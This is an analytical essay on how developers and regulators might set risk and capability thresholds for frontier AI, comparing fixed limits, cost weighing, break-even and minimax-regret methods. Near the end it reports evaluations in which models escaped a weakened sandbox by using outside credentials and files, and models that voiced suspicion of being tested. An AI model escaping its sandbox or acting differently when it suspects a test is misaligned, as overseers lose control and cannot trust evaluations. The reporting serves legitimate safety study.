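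For dangers that already exist, Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer a limit on the risk that AI adds. They would express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The regulator must also decide whether the baseline for measuring added risk includes rival companies' models. If it includes models that rivals are expected to release, each company can justify releasing a dangerous model by predicting that its rivals will do the same.

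### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

A company or regulator derives a capability threshold by setting a risk threshold, mapping the ways a model could lead to harm, and finding the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold.

A regulator could use Righetti's biology model to convert a limit on risk into a capability threshold. In the model, a hypothetical AI system raises graduates' success rate in the laboratory by 10 percentage points and the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 points. If the regulator tolerated an increase of only 0.1 points in the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the added risk grew in proportion to laboratory success, the capability threshold would be an increase of about 1.1 points in the success rate. A trial would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to detect such a small change reliably, but Righetti proposed 100 participants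 in all. The regulator could instead keep the 10-point threshold and require safeguards that remove 89% of the added risk.

The right limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. US rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A limit for biology alone should likewise be stricter than one for every kind of misuse. The right limit also depends on the period it covers, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes several years to build.

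Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but not as the only basis. Their main argument is that risk thresholds concern harm itself, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. Limits in common units, such as expected deaths, also help a developer divide its safety budget sensibly between biological and cyber risks, though risk estimates without limits would do that too. A limit fixed in advance obliges a company to act on its estimates and makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

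The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, instead of asking one person to estimate the total risk. Someone must still decide how much to value a life or a future generation, but companies already make such choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

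Weighing costs is no more robust on this point, because it needs the same estimates of probability and harm as a fixed limit does, plus an estimate of the cost of a false alarm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) criticise cost-benefit analysis for handling high uncertainty and unquantifiable harms badly.

Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which they can test more reliably. If a model exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that allowed too much estimated risk, if the model's abilities were very beneficial or the company had good reasons to distrust the estimate. This exception protects against bad estimates, but it weakens one of the best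 arguments for a limit, because the company can again decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable.

### The trade-offs behind a limit

According to Koessler and colleagues, whoever chooses a risk threshold must weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Larger benefits or more expensive safeguards justify a higher limit. Handling uncertainty means choosing how many misses to accept for each false alarm, and a regulator that worries more about misses should set a lower limit to leave a margin of safety. The same considerations determine a and b in the cutoff formula. With a fixed limit, the regulator weighs these considerations once, and developers only apply the result.

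In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer might build in such a margin by checking whether its average estimate of uplift is below the limit or, more cautiously, whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. If the limit were a doubling of novices' success on a typical task, the models in the 2025 laboratory trial would pass the first check, because the estimate was 1.42, but fail the second, because the interval reached 2.62. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study whenever the interval overlaps the limit.

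### The cost ratio hidden in a cap on errors

A developer could also put the limit on its own errors, for example by resolving to miss no more than 5% of dangerous models. Under Neyman and Pearson's theory of hypothesis tests, the developer will have the fewest false alarms within this limit if it treats a model as dangerous when the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value, set so that the miss rate is exactly 5%.

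Weighing costs leads to a rule of the same form, but the developer calculates the critical value from the prior and the two costs. Under a cap, it needs to know only how dangerous models score. A cap therefore has an advantage when the costs are in dispute, although the developer still needs reference models that it knows to be dangerous.

Every cap still implies a cost ratio. In the earlier test, harmless models score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A 5% cap on misses puts the score cutoff at 0.36, where the likelihood ratio is 0.275. With a prior of 10%, the odds against danger are 9 to 1, so this cutoff would suit someone who thinks a miss is 9/0.275, or about 33, times as bad as a false alarm. The last three columns of the table give the implied ratio for different priors.

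| Cap on misses | Score cutoff | Harmless models treated as dangerous | Implied ratio, prior 1% | Implied ratio, prior 10% | Implied ratio, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.16 | 12% | 72 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 36% | 360 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 1% | −0.33 | 63% | 1,400 | 130 | 14 |

A developer that keeps a 5% cap while its models become more likely to be dangerous is therefore acting as if misses had become less serious. The same is true if it keeps the cap when the test improves. If the two averages were 3 standard deviations apart, the implied ratio at a 10% prior would fall from 33 to 14, because the developer would use the whole improvement to reduce false alarms and still miss 5% of dangerous models. A developer that weighed the costs would use part of the improvement to catch more dangerous models.

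A limit on expected harm also implies a cost for false alarms. Let h be the harm that a dangerous model would do without safeguards, p the probability that the model is dangerous, and L the largest expected harm that the regulator tolerates. The model exceeds the limit when p × h > L, that is, when p > L/h. Under the cost rule, if safeguards prevent all the harm and cost c whether or not the model is dangerous, the cutoff for p is c/h. The two rules agree only when L equals c. Using the same L for every model therefore amounts to treating every false alarm as equally costly, however useful the model is.

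### Equal risks, unequal benefits

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator tolerates $300 million of expected harm a year from each model. One model plans laboratory protocols and another finds software flaws. Each has a 5% chance of having a capability that would do $10 billion of damage a year. Restrictions would prevent all of that damage, but they would cost $100 million a year in lost benefits for the laboratory model and $2 billion for the software model. The last row shows the laboratory model with a 2% chance of having the capability instead of 5%.

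| Model | Expected harm | Cost of restricting it | Fixed limit of $300 million | Weighing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory model, 5% chance of danger | $500 million | $100 million | Restrict | Restrict |
| Flaw-finder, 5% chance of danger | $500 million | $2 billion | Restrict | Leave open |
| Laboratory model, 2% chance of danger | $200 million | $100 million | Leave open | Restrict |

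An ALARP rule would easily resolve the disagreement in the last row, because it would require the restrictions even below the limit when they cost less than the harm they prevent. The disagreement over the flaw-finder is harder to resolve. Its cutoff under the cost rule is 2/10, or 20%, and restricting it at 5% costs $1.5 billion more than it saves.

A supporter of the limit would reply that most victims of an attack would receive none of the $2 billion, and that nobody should have to bear an intolerable risk for someone else's gain. Raman and colleagues take this view, arguing that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, though they want regulators to provide guidance on weighing benefits against lower risks. A supporter might add that the $2 billion figure probably came from the company that wants to sell the model.

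A defender of weighing costs would answer that restricting the flaw-finder also puts people at risk without their consent, because unfixed software leaves its users open to attack. The company can also distort its estimate of harm as easily as its estimate of benefit. A regulator that gave the flaw-finder a higher limit because of its usefulness would be weighing costs too.

Part of this dispute disappears if the limit applies to net harm. If $400 million of the $2 billion benefit comes from preventing attacks, the flaw-finder's net expected harm is $100 million, which falls within the limit. The rest is a moral disagreement about whether other benefits, such as income or convenience, can make up for a risk of harm to people who don't share in them.

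### Risk thresholds in company policies and law

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that companies mostly rely on capabilities and often leave out a safety margin.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, who were asked about 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored 1.56, and the statement that AI companies alone should set them scored −1.43. The idea of a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks scored −0.67. About a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that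 thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement.

The survey also measured agreement with the central proposal of Koessler and colleagues, that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Respondents from the private sector were roughly neutral (−0.08), while the others mostly agreed (0.70). The survey may have made thresholds seem more accepted than they are, because Schuett worked on both the proposal and the survey, and the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. In a public consultation held at about the same time, participants recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues more often than any other source, but one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

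Company policies contain little that would count as a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI sets a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain attacks. Neither company gives a probability, so it is unclear whether it would accept a yearly chance of such harm of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

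The low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria, which are based on the view that AI companies should set limits as older industries do. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But even a company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest such figure among the study's four areas.

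The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires them to set criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin for problems such as abilities that testers failed to elicit and safeguards that users get around. Companies can state their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as ranges of probability and of damage in euros.

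California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could discourage companies from publishing numerical limits, because a company that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year would have much less room to argue that it had complied than one that promised to avoid "severe" risk.

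## Choosing a cutoff when the costs are uncertain

Without a fixed limit, a developer has to weigh the costs of error for each model. The formula for the cutoff requires single numbers, but the developer usually has only ranges. For biology, plausible estimates of the harm give cutoffs from 0.05% to 11%. A developer that put the chance of danger at 2% would restrict its model under some of those estimates and release it under others. It can still make a defensible choice without claiming to know the costs.

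### The cost ratio that would reverse the decision

In break-even analysis, the developer starts with its probability p that a model has the dangerous capability and calculates how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss would have to be to justify restrictions. This ratio is (1 − p)/p, or 49 when p is 2%. The developer then only has to judge whether the true ratio is above or below that number.

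The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that government agencies take the same approach and ask how large a regulation's benefits must be to justify it. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion a year whether or not a model is dangerous. If the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the safeguards are justified only if they would prevent at least $50 billion of harm a year when it is dangerous, or about 5,700 deaths at the value Righetti uses. His medians imply about 12,000 extra deaths. A developer that finds it plausible that safeguards would prevent at least 5,700 deaths a year can justify them without choosing between his medians and the much higher means.

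Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied to Sunstein that people who are too uncertain to estimate a quantity may also be bad at naming its highest and lowest values. They tend to leave out extreme values, because close-knit groups discourage dissent and years without a disaster make one seem impossible. His examples of disasters that officials failed to foresee include a deep-water oil rig blowout and a nuclear meltdown after a tsunami.

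He also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the developer sees an 80% chance that safeguards would prevent $10 billion of harm and a 20% chance that they would prevent $1,000 billion. The harm prevented is probably below the $50 billion break-even point, but its average is $208 billion, so the safeguards are well worth having.

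When agencies can't put bounds on a benefit, Sunstein suggests comparing it with something that already has a price, such as a life, which US regulators value at roughly $9 million. He thinks a modest improvement in water quality should be worth less than that, but Farber points out that even a modest improvement in a large body of water could be worth more to a fishery. The $9 million comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, so it is an odd guide to the value of other things. Righetti's $8.75 million is the same kind of figure, and it may be a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid an epidemic.

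Break-even analysis can also make a decision look like a choice between one proposal and doing nothing. Farber describes a US Justice Department regulation on prison safety that passed its break-even test so easily that commentators asked for stricter rules, which the department declined to write. An AI developer could similarly show that filters are worth their cost and never ask whether it should restrict the model to vetted users. It can avoid this by repeating the analysis for each stricter safeguard, comparing only its extra cost with the extra harm it prevents.

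### Comparing tests over a range of cutoffs

A developer often has to choose a test before anyone has agreed on the costs. It can do so by comparing the tests at every cutoff it considers plausible. Vickers and Elkin introduced a graph for this, the decision curve, for medical tests in 2006. At each cutoff p*, the graph shows a test's net benefit, which is

dangerous models caught − harmless models restricted × p*/(1 − p*)

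At a cutoff of 10%, for example, nine false alarms cancel out one dangerous model caught.

Two tests from earlier illustrate this. On the easy test, 98% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones pass, while on the hard test 50% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones pass. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and that the developer makes the best use of whichever test it has. Without a test, it can only restrict every model or none. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 models.

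| Cutoff (p*) | Easy test | Hard test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 91 | 91 |
| 2% | 91 | 82 | 82 |
| 5% | 79 | 53 | 53 |
| 10% | 58 | 49 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 46 | 0 |

The easy test is better at every cutoff in the table up to 10%, and the two tests are equally good at about 12%. A developer that believes its cutoff lies between 1% and 10% can therefore choose the easy test without knowing the exact costs. The hard test has no value at cutoffs of 5% and below, because the developer would restrict even the models that failed it.

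If the plausible range includes cutoffs on both sides of 12%, the developer needs some way to average over that range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging the loss from errors over a stated range of cutoffs, weighting a false alarm by c and a miss by 1 − c at each cutoff c. Its example is tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women whose risk is high enough. Medical sources have put the minimum risk at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The team trained two versions of a prediction program, one tuned to a 2% cutoff. Averaged over all cutoffs from 0% to 100%, the tuned version had the larger loss, 0.042 against 0.026 on one standard measure. Between 1.66% and 3%, its loss was about a fifth smaller, so a hospital that looked only at the overall score would have chosen the worse program for its patients.

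Ignoring the range is common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that tested this kind of program reported accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, which amounts to a cutoff of 50%.

The weakness of this approach is that the range of cutoffs and their weights can determine which test wins. If the developer averages evenly over cutoffs from 1% to 20%, the easy test has the smaller loss. If it extends the range to 30%, the hard test does. Flores and colleagues also derive an average that weights cutoffs evenly on a log-odds scale, so that the step from 1% to 2% counts about as much as the step from 17% to 30%. With that average, the easy test also wins over the wider range.

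Their averages also assume that a restriction costs the same whether or not the model is dangerous, which is doubtful for a model with strong hacking skills. A decision curve is also more useful to a developer choosing between tests than to one deciding about a single model whose test result is already known.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the actual situation. A planner who uses minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, a 2022 paper on infrastructure investment, says that planners like the method partly because they don't have to assign probabilities to the possible futures. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes how he and two colleagues applied it to climate policy, treating several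 climate models as possibly correct instead of combining them into one forecast.

Suppose a developer thinks the probability of danger is between 0.5% and 5%, a false alarm costs between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, and a miss costs between $10 billion and $1 trillion. With two options, applying Manski's rule requires only the highest and lowest expected loss from each. An option's worst regret is its own highest expected loss minus the other option's lowest.

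| Billions of dollars | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as dangerous | 0.475 | 4.975 | 4.9 |
| Leave it alone | 0.05 | 50 | 49.5 |

The worst case for treating the model as dangerous is a probability of 0.5%, a high-cost false alarm and a low-cost miss, which gives 4.975 − 0.05 = 4.925. The worst case for leaving it alone is a probability of 5%, a low-cost false alarm and a very high-cost miss, which gives 50 − 0.475 = 49.525. The first figure is smaller, so the developer should treat the model as dangerous.

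If the developer assumes a miss would cost at most $100 billion, the worst regret from leaving the model alone falls to about 4.5 and the choice reverses. The choice changes when that maximum is about $108 billion. The decision therefore depends on the upper end of b, which is the hardest number to estimate because it rests on events that have never happened. If b has no upper limit, the regret from leaving any model alone is also unlimited.

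A developer could instead use maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes. With the cap, the worst loss is $4.975 billion if the developer restricts the model and $5 billion if it doesn't, so the developer would still restrict it, but only narrowly. Unlike regret, maximin doesn't account for how well the other option would have done, so it leaves out the fact that a restriction costing $4.975 billion is almost entirely wasted when the danger is negligible.

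When a planner can treat some people one way and the rest another, minimax regret leads the planner to divide people between the two treatments. With Manski's formula, the developer would restrict 91% of users in the first case and 48% in the capped one. Dividing people makes sense for a medical treatment, where each patient's outcome is separate. With an AI model, attackers would use the accounts that remained open, so restricting half the users might prevent much less than half the harm.

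*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) points out that adding a third option can also change the ranking of the first two. In an invented example, filters cost $8 billion and limiting access to vetted users costs $12 billion. In the worst case, attackers do $22 billion of damage, or $7 billion if there are filters.

| Billions of dollars | Loss if there is no danger | Loss in the worst case | Worst regret, first two options | Worst regret, all three options |
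|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model open | 0 | 22 | 7 | 10 |
| Filters | 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Vetted users only | 12 | 12 | – | 12 |

With two options, the developer should leave the model open. If vetted access is added as a third, the developer should add filters instead, even though nothing about filters or open release has changed and vetted access is the worst of the three. An interest group could exploit this by proposing an option it doesn't expect anyone to adopt. A developer that averages over probabilities doesn't have this problem, because each option's average loss doesn't depend on the other options.

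### Restricting now and testing further

A developer can also postpone the final decision. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for programs that may decline to classify a case. If either error costs 1 and declining costs c, the program should classify a case as positive when the probability that it is positive is above 1 − c, as negative when that probability is below c, and otherwise decline. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the program classifies a case only if the probability is above 80% or below 20%.

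The same reasoning works when the errors have different costs. If declining to decide costs w, it is the best choice when the probability of danger is between w/b and 1 − w/a. With a = 1, b = 100 and w = 0.3, that range runs from 0.3% to 70%, which is so wide that a developer could easily justify never deciding.

A developer can't decline to classify a model or wait at Kaivanto's amber light, because the model is either available or restricted in the meantime. The developer therefore needs a provisional classification and a plan for further tests, and it can work out how much those tests are worth.

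Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, a false alarm costs $1 billion a year and a miss costs $100 billion. Not restricting the model has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100, or $2 billion. Restricting it has an expected cost of 0.98 × 1, or $0.98 billion, because there is a 98% chance that the model is harmless and the restriction is a false alarm. The developer should restrict the model, since that has the lower expected cost. A perfect test would remove this cost, so it would be worth up to $0.98 billion a year, an amount called the value of perfect information.

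A perfect test is worth the most when the probability of danger is near the cutoff, where the developer is least sure whether to release the model. If the probability were 0.1%, the test would be worth only $0.1 billion, since the developer would release the model anyway and would rarely be wrong.

Real tests are worth less. With the easy test from the decision-curve example, the developer would restrict the models that pass and clear those that fail. Its expected loss would fall from $0.98 billion to $0.43 billion, so the test is worth about $0.55 billion. The hard test is worth nothing here because the developer would restrict the model whatever the result. Failing it lowers the probability of danger only from 2% to 1.02%, still just above the cutoff of 0.99%.

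The order of testing and release also matters. Suppose a perfect test takes three months. If the developer restricts the model in the meantime, the expected loss is a quarter of $0.98 billion, or about $0.25 billion. If it releases the model first, the expected loss is $0.5 billion, even assuming it hasn't published the weights and can withdraw the model afterwards.

Kaivanto traces the economic study of this kind of choice to Arrow and Fisher, who in 1974 considered whether to develop a wilderness while people were still learning what it was worth. Because the land can be developed later but development can't be undone, preserving it for now has an additional value that a one-off comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Kaivanto also cites Gollier and colleagues (2000), who found conditions under which greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter measures early on.

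Provisional classification still requires good estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that cost-based methods rely on costs that are usually unknown too. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues that found the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

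A provisional restriction with no end date can also become permanent by default, because nobody has to justify extending it. If no better test becomes available, the developer keeps paying $0.98 billion a year. A sensible policy would name the test that could settle the question, its deadline, and the classification that will apply if there is no result by then.

### Values that people refuse to trade

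All four methods assume that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. But some people hold protected values, which they won't give up for any compensation. Kaivanto's example is someone who thinks no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. If avoiding a catastrophe is a protected value for someone, no cost ratio can express it, so a break-even point or a range of cutoffs won't help them.

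A developer can respect such a value by ruling out options that violate it before weighing costs. For example, it might decide never to publish the weights of a model that could help start an epidemic, and then compare filters with vetted access by their costs. This works only if at least one option respects the value, and withholding a model can also carry a risk of ruin.

Kaivanto observes that people who share a protected value can agree on a clear policy, but different groups can no longer reconcile their policies. No method for handling uncertain costs addresses this disagreement, because it would remain even if the groups knew every consequence.

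### Whose costs, and who chooses the numbers

Opposing groups are also likely to dispute ordinary costs and even, as Kaivanto points out, how dangerous and harmless models score on tests. These disputes don't always affect the decision. Suppose one group thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 500 times as bad. The first group would restrict a model if its probability of being dangerous were above 4.8%, and the second if it were above 0.2%. At 10%, both groups want restrictions, and at 0.1%, neither does. They disagree only when the probability is between the two cutoffs. Break-even analysis can therefore show whether a dispute over costs affects the decision, but it can't settle a dispute that does.

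The developer has a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose a false alarm costs society 1 and a miss costs it 100, so the cutoff is about 1%. If the developer loses 0.8 from a false alarm but only 2 from a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers, its cutoff is 0.8/2.8, or about 29%. It could calculate that cutoff carefully and in good faith and still release models that are far too dangerous for everyone else.

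Anterola, Ball and colleagues argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that when one company adopts a threshold that is weaker or harder to check, its rivals face pressure to match it. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the framework text that Stelling and colleagues quote, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides when borderline results call for deeper tests and can find that safeguards are insufficient.

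Whoever chooses the inputs can often choose the answer, even without a conflict of interest. Manski calls it "conflating science and advocacy" when an analyst deliberately picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen in advance. In the minimax regret example, capping the cost of a miss at $100 billion instead of $110 billion would be enough to change the answer.

Cyber crime is a realistic example because published figures for its yearly cost differ greatly. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1,000 billion. In 2024, people reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI. Suppose a model would increase cyber crime by 1%, and safeguards costing $1 billion a year would prevent all of the increase.

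| Yearly cost of cyber crime | Harm prevented | Cutoff (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (losses reported to the FBI) | $0.17 billion | Safeguards never worthwhile |
| $100 billion (low end of the estimate) | $1 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion (central estimate) | $5 billion | 20% |
| $1,000 billion (high end) | $10 billion | 10% |

Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound because it leaves out unreported crimes. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could still cite the figure accurately.

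A company has similar freedom in choosing the baseline against which it measures the risk a model adds. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers don't all use the same one.

Stating the cost ratio in advance leaves a developer less room to adjust the answer, because the ratio determines how much testing it needs. In Kaur's example with a 1% rate of harmful answers, a ratio of 100 required 915 clean prompts. The same formula gives 458 for a ratio of 10 and 1,372 for a ratio of 1,000. A developer that ran only 500 prompts could clear its model only by claiming that a miss was no more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and anyone could see the change if it had already published a ratio of 100.

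Outsiders could also set or check the inputs. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all companies, measured in the same way. Auditors could check it, and any company could go beyond this minimum. For cyber risk, they suggest basing the threshold on expected harm. Farber recommends surveying a wide pool of experts about probabilities, because outsiders are less likely to share an agency's blind spots. For values, he would rather ask the public than officials, who have no special insight into what people care about and are more exposed to lobbying.

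Outsiders still have to make the same judgements with the same poor data. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as illustrative, and found the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in deciding which companies to audit, because some people would rather tolerate unnecessary audits and others would rather let a few dangerous companies escape. Giving the choice to a public body makes it more legitimate and removes the incentive to favour one company's sales, but the body could still be wrong about the cost of an epidemic that has never happened.

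An outside threshold also needs someone to enforce it. Anterola and colleagues say that companies could compare their thresholds and submit to audits now, but that enforcement must wait for an oversight body with the power to impose consequences. Until then, a company can replace a published ratio it finds inconvenient, though it would have to do so publicly.

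## Cutoffs for biology, cyber, autonomy and persuasion compared

Developers screen each model for several dangers, and a cutoff that suits one may be far too strict or too lax for another. If false alarms cost $1 billion a year, an illustrative figure, the estimates of harm give cutoffs from 0.05% to 11% for biology and from about 3% to 33% for cyber. There are no such estimates for autonomy and persuasion, so developers have to reason about them differently.

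### Cheaper false alarms in biology and cyber

Anthropic sells its strongest models in two versions. Fable is open to the public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes mostly to vetted organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic figures in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 kept the August settings, Fable 5.2's biology blocks would be at about 9% (0.15 × 0.6) of their number before the August cut.

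A block by Fable also harms the user less than a refusal would, because Anthropic has another model answer the request, Opus 4.8 for cyber and Opus 5 for biology. The user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. If blocked requests made up half of the $1 billion cost of a false alarm in the biology example, a 91% fall in blocks would reduce that cost to about $545 million and lower the cutoff from 1% to about 0.5%.

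That holds only if the filters still stop as many attackers. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but a looser filter would also produce fewer blocks. To tell whether the filters became more accurate or just looser, outsiders would need to know how many of the blocks that no longer occur had been mistakes.

### Estimates of harm from autonomy

Autonomy covers two dangers. A model might act against people's wishes in ways they can't stop, or it might automate so much AI research that new abilities arrive faster than safeguards.

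Published assessments of loss of control describe the harm mostly in words. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts sudden and gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks, and gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. He traces the steps from a hazard to the harm but chooses not to build a quantitative model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated as very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties.

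Words like "very unlikely" are enough to rank models, but the formula takes numbers. Suppose a loss of control would kill five million people, which at Righetti's $8.75 million per death is a loss of about $44 trillion. Suppose also that safeguards costing $1 billion a year would remove the risk. The cutoff is then 0.2% if "very unlikely" means a 1% chance per year, and 23% if it means 1 in 10,000. A usable estimate would need to include the probability of the event, its size and the share of the risk that a given safeguard removes.

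In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz also fears that comparing each model with the last one will let the company rely on old arguments for too long, because it can dismiss each small change. He tentatively agrees, however, that the risk from misalignment is still low.

Tests of how models behave give more concrete numbers. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security.

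The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model escaped only when it did not suspect a test, and it suspected one in half of the scenarios, it would escape about 6% of the time outside tests.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

For the second danger, Anthropic has a numerical capability threshold. A model crosses it when the company observes that AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or expects that it will.

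Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's assessments all year. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

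In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2.

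METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's main result, that a combined benchmark score Anthropic calls AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's broader judgement and an earlier estimate by Anthropic.

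| Estimate | Speed-up | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on releasing Opus 5.5 in September | At least 1.5 | – |
| Anthropic, on releasing Mythos 5.2 in November | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |
| METR, from the growth of benchmark scores | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 | About 1.3 to 3 |
| Staff using the best internal model, on their own productivity | About 12 | – |

The last row comes from informal polls and interviews, and it measures the speed-up in parts of people's work rather than in the whole company. People can do those parts 12 times as fast while the company moves only twice as fast, because other parts take as long as before. People also tend to misjudge their own productivity. A developer that relied on such answers would badly overestimate the company's speed-up.

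Outsiders can't easily check the other rows either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Crossing this threshold is also a poor guide to how much harm will follow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Failing to notice the crossing does little immediate harm, but it delays the company's work on the safeguards it will need for the next models.

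### A break-even point for autonomy

Without an estimate of the harm, break-even analysis is more useful than a cutoff. Anthropic's actions suggest what a precaution might look like. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

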